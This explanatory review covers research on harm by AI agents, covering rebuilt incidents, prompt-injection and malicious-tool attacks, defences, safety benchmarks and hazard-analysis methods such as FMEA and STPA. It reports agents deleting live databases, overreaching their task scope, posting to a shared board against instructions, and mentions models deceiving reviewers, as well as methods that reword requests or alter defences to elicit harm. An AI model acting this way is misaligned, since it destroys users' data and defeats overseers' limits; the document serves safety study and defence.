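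They also report reproducing the harm in 89% of the 108 rebuilds, which means only that at least one model caused it at least once in each of those rebuilds. The five current models reproduced it in 57. Older or weaker models reproduced it in another 23, and in 16 more, the harm occurred only after changes, such as giving the agent more turns or adding a product detail missing from the first version. It never occurred in the remaining 12. Current models therefore seem to have stopped making some of the reported mistakes.

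The next table gives harm rates in the incident sessions. The last two columns show the main kinds of attack.

| Model | No attacker (48 rebuilds) | Any attacker (60 rebuilds) | Untrusted instructions, such as prompt injection (43 rebuilds) | Malicious or altered components (13 rebuilds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 13% | 0% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 37% | 28% | 67% |
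| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 32% | 22% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 16% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 26% | 9% | 73% |

Rebuilds with no attacker caused more harm than prompt injection on all five models. The gap for DeepSeek-V4-Flash was only one percentage point, which could easily be chance. Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 26% of sessions with no attacker and in none of the 138 sessions with prompt injection.

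Attacks as a whole caused more harm than accidents on three of the five models, because malicious components were so effective. When a user asks an agent to install a tool, the agent usually follows the setup steps, and some harmful tools do their damage as soon as the agent calls them. The results therefore don't show that accidents are generally more likely than attacks to succeed. The rates also depend heavily on which incidents the researchers chose, since differences between the rebuilt incidents explain 75% of the variation in harm and differences between models explain only 2%.

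The low rates of harm from prompt injection suggest that the models themselves resist it. Across twelve rebuilds of published injection attacks on real products, the five models caused harm in only 2 of 180 sessions. The malicious text reached the model in most of the sessions with logs. In a later rerun of eight attacks, an older model, GPT-4.1-mini, fell for five, while the current models fell for between none and four. Developers seem to have made models better at ignoring injected instructions, but the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that this skill does little to prevent accidents.

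### Which defences need an attacker?

Wang and colleagues also ran 62 of the rebuilds with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' later fixes. The table totals their results for the five models.

| Defence | Does it need malicious input? | Harmful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model, such as marking outside text as untrusted | Labels do; general rules do not | 26 of 198 (13%) |
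| Checks on tools, such as lists of allowed actions, scoped credentials and spending caps | Mostly not | 26 of 730 (4%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | No | 0 of 135 |
| Data-flow tracking, alone or with other defences | No, but the harm must involve moving data | 0 of 141 |

Labels on outside text are the defence that depends most on there being an attacker. They help a model treat a web page or an email as information rather than as a command, but the Replit rebuild contains no such command. Some checks on tools are just as specific to attacks. In one rebuild, a tool changed after the user had approved it, and checking a fingerprint of the tool's description at every call reduced the number of sessions with harm from 15 of 16 to none. That check would not have saved the SaaStr database, because nobody had tampered with the tests.

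A scoped credential, such as a password that opens only a test database, limits what an agent can do, whatever prompted the action. Requiring confirmation before a deletion does the same. Data-flow tracking records where information came from and restricts where it can go. It could stop an agent from accidentally emailing private notes to a customer, but would rarely stop it from deleting a database.

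The published results for these defences do not separate rebuilds with an attacker from those without one, so the two zeros can't show how well confirmation or data-flow tracking prevents accidents in particular. Both should help, given how they work, and the experiment is consistent with that, but nobody has measured how much they help with accidents alone.

Two features of the experiment probably make the defences look better than they would be in use. The researchers chose each defence knowing what had gone wrong in the incident, and the simulated user approved only what the task required, without getting tired or distracted. In the Replit case, a real person might well approve a request to run the tests, since the request wouldn't show that the tests erase live data.

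The researchers then altered 25 of the defended rebuilds to get past the defences. Harm rose to 28% of sessions under checks on tools, but only to 5% under data-flow tracking. They did not test confirmation this way. These tests matter more for attacks than for accidents, because an attacker who fails can try another method.

It is unclear how much the defences reduce task completion. Without a defence, GPT-5.6-luna completed the user's task in 94 of 234 sessions (40%). With confirmation it completed 7 of 27 (26%), probably because it stopped to wait for an answer or because the user declined a step it needed. It completed 18 of 27 with data-flow tracking and 57 of 120 with checks on tools. But the other four models completed a larger share of tasks with confirmation than without it, and for DeepSeek-V4-Flash the share rose from 57% to 81%. Asking for permission is unlikely to make an agent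 more capable, so the difference probably reflects which rebuilds had this defence. The figures show that confirmation can reduce completion for one model, but they don't give a reliable estimate of how much.

Wang and colleagues also compared imposing a rule with removing an opportunity, in an experiment that recreated the start of the Hugging Face intrusion, when agents with impossible tasks found a message board. They gave 70 agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 separate workspaces and left 35 of them without a key they needed. When a configuration file listed a shared message board, 11 of those 35 agents used it to ask for their key. When the same line listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

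In a larger run, the instructions forbade messages to other workers, but 39 of the 50 agents without a key posted anyway. That run also included a sentence about scoring that the original reports lack, so it can't show whether the rule had any effect. The rule alone was not enough, though, and the researchers recommend keeping shared services out of test environments.

### A warning at the right moment

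The transcripts suggest that agents often caused harm because they did not recognise the hazard. Wang and colleagues had another model read 164 harmful sessions by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In 64 of them, the agent had received information that revealed the hazard before it acted. The agent did not name the hazard in its own text before the harmful step in any of the 164 sessions.

They tested this explanation by adding a note to the output of every tool. In the Replit rebuild, the note warned that the tests erase the live database. Each model ran on the 7 to 11 rebuilds where it had caused harm most often, nearly all of which had no attacker. Without the note, each model caused harm in 85% to 98% of these sessions.

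| Change to the rebuild | Harmful sessions, by model |
|---|---|
| A neutral note of the same length | 83% to 98% |
| A note with the fact but not its consequence | 58% to 82% |
| The existing rule, repeated in the user's message | 67% to 80% |
| A note with both the hazard and its consequence | 1 of 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at most 62% for the others |

The comparison with the neutral note rules out the possibility that any extra text would have made the agents more careful. Spelling out the consequence also mattered, since the harm rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 was still 58% when it was given the fact alone. For at least one other model, more than half of the sessions ended in harm even after a full warning, so a warning does not replace a limit on what the agent can do.

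The researchers also returned to 208 harmful sessions, changed one thing just before the harmful step and reran the same model from that point. In 118 sessions, at least one change cut the harm by half or more. In 94 of those, the harm occurred because the task included the harmful step or because the agent had never seen the hazard. Removing text written by an attacker made the difference in only 13 sessions. But the model saw the hazard and acted anyway in 22 of the 49 harmful sessions by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 15 of the 49 by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

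Someone can write a warning of this kind only if they know about the hazard, and the researchers knew because the accident had already happened. A company that wants to warn its agent before an accident happens needs some other way to find the hazard.

### How far do the rebuilds resemble real products?

All 108 rebuilds used simulated services and invented data, and the five models worked inside a simple program the researchers had written. Real products have their own instructions, tools and safeguards, so Wang and colleagues also tested two of them, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code, on ten rebuilds of destructive incidents. Both ran unattended, with approval prompts switched off.

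Both products failed the same one of the ten cases, and they failed it every time. In that case, Apple's iCloud service has moved a user's documents online and left empty placeholders on the computer. The agent copies the placeholders to a new folder and deletes the originals. Neither product caused harm in any of its 27 sessions on the other nine cases. In the Replit rebuild, both asked for permission because of the code freeze.

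The low rate seems to come mainly from the models and the choice of cases rather than the products' safeguards. The same two models did almost as well in the researchers' own program, where GPT-5.6-sol caused harm in 3 of 30 sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4 of 30. Ten cases with three runs each could also easily miss rarer failures.

In seven of the rebuilds where harm occurred, the control differed from the incident version in more than the hazard, so part of the measured effect may have another cause. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents from their records alone, the two versions agreed on whether the incident repeated in only six cases. However, the results were stable when the researchers repeated 15 of the rebuilds 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna, and the controls caused no harm in 600 sessions. The experiments are good evidence that particular hazards cause harm, but they are a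 poor guide to how often real agents cause it.

Newer models may also do better. On 63 of the rebuilds, Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused harm in 12% of its sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the five earlier models. Another 30 rebuilds produced no result because Anthropic's safety filter returned empty replies.

### What do safety benchmarks test?

Developers usually compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. One well-known benchmark, InjecAgent, combines 17 ordinary tools with 62 attacks to make 1,054 cases. In each case, a tool returns text that contains an attacker's instruction. Kumar and colleagues compared these cases with their registry of real events. All the cases involve an attacker, but 92 failures in the registry did not. By their mapping, the cases also cover only 3 of the 12 kinds of system in the registry.

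This is hardly a fault in InjecAgent, whose designers built it to measure prompt injection. It becomes a problem if a company treats a good score as evidence that its agent is safe in general. Kumar and colleagues' mapping to kinds of system is also debatable, because InjecAgent runs on one generic program and they had to decide which real products its tools resembled.

The wider field is less lopsided. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, reviewed 40 benchmarks and sorted them by the main source of pressure on the agent:

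- malicious content in the agent's surroundings: 13
- interaction between several agents: 9
- the structure of the task, such as pressure to meet a target: 8
- the agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown: 6
- a user who asks for something harmful: 4

By these labels, 17 of the 40 depend on malicious content or a harmful request, and 14 depend on neither. The other nine involve several agents and are mixed. One gives some of the agents hostile personalities, and another studies how cooperating agents leak private information when there is no adversary.

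But few of the 14 resemble the accidents in the catalogues. They mostly test whether an agent will break a rule to meet a target, resist being switched off or handle physical dangers in a simulated home. Li and colleagues found no benchmark designed mainly to test whether small errors grow over a long task or whether an agent acts on facts it has made up. All six benchmarks devoted to agents' memory test attacks, and none tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction when it summarises a long conversation to save space. An assistant that was supposed only to suggest deletions has already lost its instruction this way and deleted more than 200 emails. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt this incident, GPT-5.6-luna caused no harm in 33 sessions, so losing an instruction may not always cause harm.

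These gaps would be less serious if scores on attack benchmarks predicted behaviour in ordinary work. Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four benchmarks: one with harmful requests, two with prompt injection and one testing whether agents break rules under pressure to meet targets. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. W was 0.10, no better than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 broke rules under pressure least often, in 12% of runs, but followed every injected instruction in the AgentDojo benchmark. Grok 4.20 broke rules most often, in 67% of runs, but followed the fewest injected instructions in AgentDojo.

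The result needs some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 and two other models followed every injection in AgentDojo and none in InjecAgent, although both benchmarks are supposed to measure the same weakness. Ten of the 12 models scored exactly zero in InjecAgent, so it could hardly rank them. Part of the disagreement must therefore come from how the benchmarks work. Either way, a buyer can't infer from a good score against attackers that a model will be careful when there are none.

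### Tests that begin with a harmless request

Several recent tests start with requests that no filter would flag as suspicious. They report high rates of harm, but the designers of most of these tests chose or searched for tasks likely to produce it. The results show that such failures are possible, but they don't measure how often the failures occur in everyday use.

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) presents BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 desktop tasks. A third look harmless until the agent sees the context, a third are ambiguous, and a third are contradictory or impossible. In one task, the user asks the agent to run a script that tidies a folder. The folder contains two scripts, and agents often guess from the names and run the one that deletes everything.

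On average, the nine models tested showed an intention to press on regardless in 80.8% of tasks and did so in 41.3%. Some models looked safe only because they lacked the skill to do harm. Llama-3.2-11B showed an intention to take the harmful action in 88.8% of tasks but completed it in 17.7%. Telling the models to consider safety and context reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, automated the search for such tasks. Their system, AutoElicit, takes an ordinary computer task, uses a language model to suggest what could go wrong, and rewords the request slightly. If the agent completes the new version safely, AutoElicit tries again, up to ten times, while other models check that the request still looks realistic and harmless. In one example, the user wanted an account with restricted access, and the agent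 weakened the login settings for the whole machine.

The main results for Claude 4.5 Haiku cover only tasks on which it had caused no harm in five ordinary runs. Rewording led to harm in up to 72.5% of the starting points for system tasks and 60.8% for tasks across several applications. The researchers then gave seven other agents 117 rewordings that people had checked, and 35% to 54% of the rewordings caused harm in at least one of three runs. Only about a tenth of the starting points led to harm that the automatic judge rated high or critical, and human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of a sample of the successes. This kind of search is useful for discovering hazards, but it is somewhat like an attack because it deliberately looks for wording that leads to failure.

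An attacker can be involved even when the user's request is harmless. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-BLIND, a benchmark of 300 tasks with innocent instructions. In 159 of them, the agent's surroundings contain a threat that somebody must have placed there, such as a phishing site or a misleading pop-up. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of all the tasks. The rate on the 141 tasks without such a threat, which is more relevant to accidents, was 62.4%. Safety instructions and a purpose-built defence gave only limited protection.

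Overeager-Gen is probably the most informative of these tests for a company choosing a coding agent. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, used it to produce 500 harmless coding tasks, each with at least one opportunity to do more than the user asked. For example, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains some rubbish, some project files and the only backup of a set of passwords. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. The researchers kept a task only if a scripted cautious agent took fewer of its opportunities to overstep than a scripted reckless one.

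The researchers found that a common way of writing such tests can hide the problem, because an agent told exactly what it may touch can simply follow the list. In 76 tasks, one model running in Claude Code never overreached when the request stated the scope, but did so in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed that statement. In the full set of 500 tasks, where other features also varied, the difference for the same model was only 2.6 percentage points. A clear statement of scope may still be a simple precaution. It probably helps most when the agent can see what it is about to delete, and least when the hazard is hidden, as in the Replit rebuild.

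Across about 7,500 runs, overreach ranged from 0.2% to 27.7% depending on the product and the model. These rates are probably somewhat too high, because when people checked a sample of 50 runs, they agreed with only about three-quarters of the cases the automatic judge had flagged and found none it had missed. In *SNARE* (2026), a follow-up that adapts its scenarios to provoke overreach, about one in five harmless tasks triggered it.

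The rate of overreach depended more on the product than on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 27.7% of tasks in Claude Code but in 1.1% in OpenHands, an open-source agent that stops to ask before it continues. OpenHands also completed slightly more tasks, 74.8% against 69.9%, averaged over the models tested in both products. The comparison may favour OpenHands, because Qu and colleagues left out its runs that exceeded the time limit.

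## How do safety engineers look for hazards, and how well does it work for AI?

Safety engineers search a design for hazards before anyone is harmed. In this search, called a hazard analysis, they follow a set procedure to consider each part, step or command in turn. A security team could use one to write in advance the kind of warning that Wang and colleagues could write only after an accident. Analysts using these methods find possible accidents that an attack matrix leaves out, including some in which nothing breaks. But the methods don't give trustworthy failure probabilities for AI, their results depend heavily on who uses them, and researchers have barely tested them on agents.

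The methods are easiest to compare on one small case. An online shop has a coding agent that fixes bugs in a staging copy of its site. The agent holds a token that lets it create and delete storage volumes at the shop's hosting company. One volume holds the live orders. The hosting company carries out any command that comes with a valid token, and a backup program copies the orders every night. The case resembles PocketOS, but it and all its scores and probabilities are invented.

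### FMEA: how could each part fail?

FMEA, or failure modes and effects analysis, starts from the parts of a system. *An Analysis of Early-Stage Functional Safety Analysis Methods* (2025) sets out the usual steps. The analyst lists what each part is supposed to do, how it could fail to do it, why that might happen and what would follow. The analyst then scores the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the failure (occurrence) and the difficulty of noticing it in time (detection), multiplies the three scores, and proposes remedies. *Beyond the ML Model* (2023), a study of text-to-image software, uses scales from 1 to 10, on which 10 is worst. One row for the shop might contain these entries:

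| Column | Entry | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The agent chooses which volume to delete after a test | – |
| Failure mode | It chooses the live volume | – |
| Effect | The shop closes and loses a day's orders | Severity 9 |
| Cause | The two volumes have similar names | Occurrence 3 |
| Existing control | A log records the deletion afterwards | Detection 8 |

Multiplying the three scores gives the risk priority number, here 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. If the shop made the agent display a volume's contents and when it was last used before deleting it, the detection score might fall from 8 to 3, which would lower the risk priority number to 81.

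The weak point is the occurrence score, because nobody knows how often a new agent will confuse two volumes. Suppose another row, for a backup program that stops unnoticed, scores 7 × 4 × 6 = 168. The wrong-volume row is then the first priority. If the team had guessed 2 instead of 3 for the wrong-volume row's occurrence, that row would have scored 144 and the backup program would have come first.

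Multiplying the scores can also rank a minor failure above a severe one. A misplaced button with scores of 2, 8 and 8 gets 128, while a permanent loss of all data with scores of 10, 2 and 6 gets only 120. Careful teams therefore deal with the most severe rows whatever their product. Each row also covers only one failure, but the shop would lose its orders for good only if a deletion and a backup failure happened together.

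### Fault trees: which failures together cause the loss?

To build a fault tree, an analyst starts from a loss and works down to the events that could produce it, joining them with AND gates, where every event must happen, and OR gates, where one is enough. Engineers at Bell Laboratories developed the method in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, according to Abdulkhaleq and Wagner's *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (2015).

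Suppose the shop wants to know how likely it is to lose its live orders permanently in a given year. Three events matter:

- *A*: the agent deletes the live volume (probability 0.02)
- *B*: an employee deletes it by mistake (0.01)
- *C*: nobody can restore the latest backup (0.05)

The loss requires (*A* OR *B*) AND *C*. If the events are independent, the calculation has two steps:

- Pr(*A* or *B*) = 1 − (1 − 0.02)(1 − 0.01) = 0.0298
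- Pr(loss) = 0.0298 × 0.05 = 0.00149, or about once in 670 years

The analyst also looks for minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of events that are enough to cause the loss. Here, the sets are *A* with *C* and *B* with *C*. Reassuringly, no single mistake is enough.

But suppose the backup program stores its copies on the live volume, which is where PocketOS's visible backups were. Deleting the volume then deletes the backups too, so *C* is certain once *A* or *B* has happened, and either mistake alone is enough to cause the loss. The probability of loss rises 20-fold to 0.0298, or about once in 34 years. The gates in the diagram don't change, so an analyst who didn't know where the copies were would have no reason to doubt the first figure.

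Agents make shared causes of failure more likely. The shop might add a second agent to review deletions and estimate that each agent misses one dangerous deletion in ten, so that both miss one in a hundred. But if both agents run the same model, a name that misleads one will probably mislead the other, and the rate at which both miss could be close to one in ten. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite recent experiments in which agents running the same model often failed together, and warn against multiplying their reliabilities for this reason. Multiplying is also invalid when an attacker deliberately disables two safeguards.

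### HAZOP: how could a step depart from its intention?

HAZOP (hazard and operability study) comes from the chemical industry. A team states what each step in a process is meant to do, then applies a fixed list of guide words to that intention, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". Each word suggests a way the step could deviate, and the team works out the possible causes and consequences.

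The intention here is that the agent deletes the temporary volume it made for a test. Two guide words are enough to show how the method works:

- "Other than": the agent deletes a volume other than the temporary one. This is the failure from the FMEA row.
- "More": the command removes more than the orders or test files the agent had in mind. To work out what "more" could include, the team looks up what the hosting company erases along with a volume, and learns that any backups stored there go too.

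The second guide word therefore leads the team to the shared cause that invalidated the fault tree. The team could have found this cause without HAZOP, but would have needed another reason to look for it.

HAZOP works best when people have written down every step, as they do for a chemical plant. An agent chooses many of its steps as it goes. At PocketOS, nobody had intended the agent to delete anything during its task, so a team applying the guide words to the intended steps might have had no deletion to examine.

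### STPA: when could a command be unsafe?

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the commands that people and programs give and the information they receive. Nancy Leveson developed it at MIT because many accidents in complex systems happen without any part breaking. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) describes STPA's four steps, which apply to the shop as follows.

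1. **Define the losses and hazards.** The shop must not lose customers' records or become unable to trade. The hazard is that somebody or something removes storage the business still needs.
2. **Draw the control structure.** The owner gives the agent tasks and rules. The agent tells the hosting company to create or delete volumes. In return, the agent receives a list of volumes, and the owner receives a summary of the work.
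3. **Find the unsafe control actions.** The analyst considers four ways in which each command could cause the hazard.
4. **Find the loss scenarios.** The analyst works out why each unsafe command might occur, for example because a controller has a wrong picture of the system or receives no feedback.

The table applies the third step to the command "delete volume".

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
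|---|---|
| The agent does not give the command | Old test volumes use up the shop's storage allowance, and the live site can't save new orders |
| The agent gives the command | It deletes a volume that the business still needs |
| The agent gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order | It deletes the old volume before the copy to a new one has finished |
| The agent stops too soon or continues too long | A clean-up that should cover test volumes continues into the rest of the list |

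The last type applies only to actions that continue for some time, such as a clean-up, and not to a single deletion. The first type is easy to overlook because people who worry about an agent's deletions seldom consider the harm from failing to delete something.

The fourth step can uncover a deletion in which every component works as designed. For example, the owner might ask the agent to reduce costs by removing unused volumes. The hosting company marks a volume as unused when no running program is connected to it, and its list is accurate. The shop's invoicing program runs only on the last day of the month, so its volume is marked as unused the rest of the time. The token is valid, and the hosting company carries out the agent's commands to delete every marked volume, as the owner asked, including the one the invoicing program needs.

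Every part did its job. The owner meant volumes that were no longer needed, the list showed volumes that were not connected at the time, and the agent had no information to distinguish the two. An analyst using STPA would find this scenario by comparing what the agent needs to know to delete a volume safely with the feedback it receives. The remedy might be to show each volume's owner and last use, or to delay deletion for longer than any program's normal cycle. A thoughtful analyst could also find the scenario with FMEA by treating "no longer needed" as part of the agent's function, but a list of failing parts would not suggest it.

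STPA takes a lot of work. In *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*, Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) calculate that a small system with 20 control actions can have 80 unsafe control actions, at four types per action, and 320 loss scenarios, at four kinds per unsafe action. Even the shop's agent, with only two commands, could have 8 unsafe control actions and 32 loss scenarios.

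The results also depend on the analysts, whose values and assumptions affect what they count as a loss and where they draw the system's boundary, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge. If nobody remembers the invoicing program when drawing the diagram, the analysis will probably miss it. Rismani and colleagues suggest having several people with different backgrounds do the analysis separately and compare their lists.

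### From a hazard to a rule the agent can't break

A hazard analysis prevents harm only if somebody acts on it. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) show how to turn its results into rules that software enforces outside the agent. Their example is a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. A user adds an appointment at an STD clinic that clashes with a work meeting. The agent resolves the clash by moving the meeting, but it also tells the user's colleagues why, which reveals the user's medical treatment even though no attacker is involved.

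Doshi and colleagues adapt STPA by listing everyone the agent affects, what each of them values, and how the agent could damage it. The user values privacy, so an email may not contain information that should be kept private from its recipient. The user's colleagues value prompt notice, so after every change to an event the agent must send one message to each person attending. A program checks each tool call against these rules before the call takes effect, and can block it, allow it, require another call, or ask the user.

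The researchers tested the rules in a mathematical model of the agent and its tools. An automatic search quickly found sequences of actions that leaked private data without the rules, but it found none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The search covered every sequence up to a set length, so it provides stronger evidence than a few trial runs would. But all the data in the model was correctly labelled, and the researchers had not yet built the program that would enforce the rules on a real agent. The shop could use a similar rule to block the deletion of any volume without the label "temporary", though the rule would fail if somebody put that label on the wrong volume.

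### ISO 21448 and the operational design domain

Car makers have a standard, ISO 21448, for hazards that arise when nothing is broken. Published in 2022, it covers the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, while the older ISO 26262 covers malfunctions. Under ISO 21448, engineers look for limits in what the system can do, such as a camera that can't see lane markings in low sun. They also look for foreseeable misuse, such as a driver letting go of the wheel because the lane-keeping system has worked well all week. "Misuse" here means a mistake or a bad habit, not deliberate harm, and other standards cover attacks.

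Engineers sort driving scenarios by whether they are harmful and whether they are known. They change the design to address the known harmful scenarios, and test widely to find the unknown ones until they judge the remaining risk acceptable. For the shop, two volumes with similar names become a known harmful scenario once somebody notices them, while the monthly invoicing program remains an unknown one until somebody thinks of it. Approving every request from the agent without reading it would be a foreseeable misuse by the owner.

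The standard covers vehicles, so applying it to AI is an analogy. The analogy is useful because a team that adopts the approach has to consider limits and bad habits as well as faults. But the search for unknown scenarios is harder for an agent, because a car's situations, though hugely varied, all involve driving on roads, while a general agent may receive any request in any company's systems.

Engineers of automated vehicles narrow the search for hazards by defining an operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is designed to work properly. A car might drive itself safely on a motorway in clear weather but not on city streets or in snow. Khlaaf proposes that developers define such a domain for every AI system, in five categories. The examples apply these categories to the shop.

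| Category | What the shop might specify |
|---|---|
| Application | Fixing bugs in the staging copy of the site |
| Users and other people involved | A developer who is on duty and can answer questions |
| Vector, or the route by which harm could occur | Commands to the hosting company |
| Protected characteristics, such as age or disability | Little direct relevance to deletion, but the team still checks |
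| Assets | Live orders, backups and tokens |

The team then considers what could go wrong within these conditions, and what would happen if the agent went outside them. For the shop, a sensible limit is to let the agent delete only volumes it created during the same task. Such a limit needs to be enforced, because an agent may stray from its task, as the PocketOS agent did when it found a token.

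Khlaaf argues that nobody can properly assess the risks of a general-purpose model without a defined domain, because the model has too many possible uses. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. Doshi and colleagues limit their method to single-task agents, because it is difficult to state precise safety requirements for an agent that can do almost anything. Rismani and colleagues met the same problem with image generators. They found "use of the demo" too vague a boundary for an analysis, so they narrowed it to a film-maker producing a storyboard for a client.

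Hazard analysis therefore works better for a company that gives an agent a defined job than for the developer of the underlying model, because the company can list its volumes and limit the agent's commands. The developer can't know how every customer names its volumes, although it can analyse common jobs and build in safe defaults.

### Is FMEA suitable for AI?

Khlaaf rejects both FMEA and fault trees for AI. Engineers created them for hardware, whose parts fail at random and at rates that manufacturers can measure. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a flaw in the design causes them and only a change in the design removes them. AI is harder still because developers design how a model learns but not what it learns. Khlaaf concludes that the random-failure assumption is wrong for AI, and that a list of failing parts will miss harm caused by the way parts interact.

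The objection to the numbers is convincing. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) illustrates the problem in its example of FMECA, a version of FMEA that ranks failures by severity and probability. In the example, a model behaves well in training only in order to deceive its human reviewers. The paper rates the severity as "catastrophic" and the occurrence as "low but non-zero", and concludes that the resulting score is extreme and justifies major investment. Investment may well be justified, but the calculation adds nothing to the argument, because the probability of almost any catastrophe could be called "low but non-zero".

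Pan and colleagues, who want to keep FMEA for AI, largely agree about the numbers. They use published accounts of incidents only to classify causes, because these accounts, like the incident catalogues, lack a denominator. A company could supply one for its own agents by counting tool calls or hours of work. Pan and colleagues warn that even this evidence may no longer apply once somebody changes the model, the prompt or a tool.

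The objection to FMEA as a way of finding hazards is weaker. In *Beyond the ML Model*, analysts applied it to the filters that prepare training data for an image generator and listed 22 failure modes. One was that a filter for removing foreign words would also remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. Artists from those groups might then find that the software didn't recognize their words. This is the kind of systematic flaw Khlaaf has in mind, and the analysts found it with FMEA. They judged 12 of the 22 to have clear social or ethical consequences.

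The distinction between random and systematic failure is also less clear for language models than for ordinary software. The shared database in the rebuilt Replit deletion was a systematic cause, but the same model could delete the records in one session and leave them intact in the next. A company can estimate how often such a failure occurs in a test by repeating the test many times, but it can't assume the estimate holds for other tasks.

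FMEA can miss interactions, as Khlaaf says, and its current supporters have changed it to address this. Pan and colleagues add failures in an agent's cycle of planning and acting, in its conduct, and in how several agents work together. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, yet no single component appears to have failed. This version of FMEA answers much of the criticism, partly because it no longer resembles the hardware method that Khlaaf criticised.

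Some engineers now use FMEA on agents that are already running, to decide which problems people should review first. In *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026) ran an early-stage accounting agent 220 times on invented documents, some with deliberate errors. They replaced FMEA's detection score with exposure, which is how widely and for how long a failure has effects. Fixed rules sent 243 findings to human reviewers and left 10,210 less severe ones to automatic tracking. Reviewers therefore saw only about one in 43 findings, but this alone doesn't show that the rules chose the right ones. The monitors also couldn't distinguish documents with planted errors from clean ones, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together hid the difference.

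On this evidence, FMEA is a reasonable way to list failures and rank them by severity, as long as engineers don't rely on the product of the scores or examine only single parts. Khlaaf would partly agree, since the report allows FMEA for individual components within a wider assessment.

### Has anyone shown that STPA works better?

The most detailed application of STPA to AI is PHASE, a guide that Rismani and colleagues developed from three case studies. These covered a Dutch hospital's statistical model for predicting sepsis in premature babies, a learning program for adjusting insulin doses, and the use of image generators for storyboards. The lead author carried out the analyses after meeting the developers of the two medical systems, interviewing eight people about the image generators, and hearing from 15 artists who use them.

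The four steps worked for all three systems, though the researchers had to adapt some of them. They widened the idea of a loss to include privacy and creativity, added a loss scenario in which a model's abilities or uses change faster than its safeguards, and allowed a component's role to change. The sepsis alarm, for example, only informs doctors if they may ignore it, but in effect controls them if the hospital requires them to follow it, which creates different hazards. A test of the model alone might find acceptable accuracy, yet a baby could still die because a doctor misunderstood an alarm.

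The study is good evidence that analysts can apply STPA to AI and identify plausible hazards. It is weaker evidence that they find the most important ones, because the researchers mainly checked the hazards against published research and expert opinion. Students on a graduate course also tried the guide, which helped the researchers improve its wording. None of the three systems studied was an agent.

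Two comparisons with FMEA are more informative. In the first, *Beyond the ML Model*, the lead analyst applied both STPA and FMEA to three stages of an image generator's development and use. Each of the six analyses took 10 to 12 hours. For the preparation of training data, FMEA produced 22 failure modes. The STPA results for the same stage, reported in the PHASE guide, contain 22 unsafe control actions.

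The FMEA list concerns filters that remove too much, too little or the wrong things, while many STPA entries concern people, such as an ethics team that sends its requirements to the product team too late. This difference suggests that the methods complement each other. But the same person led both analyses, so ideas from one could easily have influenced the other.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a controlled experiment at the University of Stuttgart, dividing 21 students into three groups of seven. Each group used the same three methods, a different one for each system, to list software safety requirements for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system.

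| Method | Share of all the requirements reported | Types of requirement covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault tree | 23% | 30% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

In the experiment, STPA produced about 36% more requirements than FMEA and took 23% longer, so it yielded slightly more per minute. Raeisdanaei and colleagues report a claim by Leveson and Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook, that STPA takes less time than older methods. The experiment is evidence against that claim, at least for beginners.

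The result favours STPA less strongly than the table suggests. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the first measure "recall", which normally means the share of all true answers that somebody found. Here the total is everything the groups reported, so the three shares add up to 100%. A method that encourages long lists will do well on this measure even if some of the entries are unimportant. The experiment also included only nine analyses, three for each method, and most of the students had little experience of safety work. The systems contained no machine learning, so the experiment can't show which method is better for AI.

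Both comparisons also measure one list against another. A stronger test would have teams analyse a system before its release and check how many of its later accidents were on their lists. Wang and colleagues' catalogue would be a good source of cases for a version of this test. Analysts who had not heard about an accident could receive a description of the product as it was before the accident.

### Can language models do the analysis?

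STPA takes a lot of work, which makes it an obvious task for a language model, but early results were mixed. *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to analyse an automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand, and compared the results with published expert analyses. ChatGPT was too unreliable to use without human help. Repeated exchanges between the model and an analyst worked better, and may have outperformed experts alone. Raeisdanaei and colleagues summarise two other early studies, which found that half or fewer of the model's suggestions were correct.

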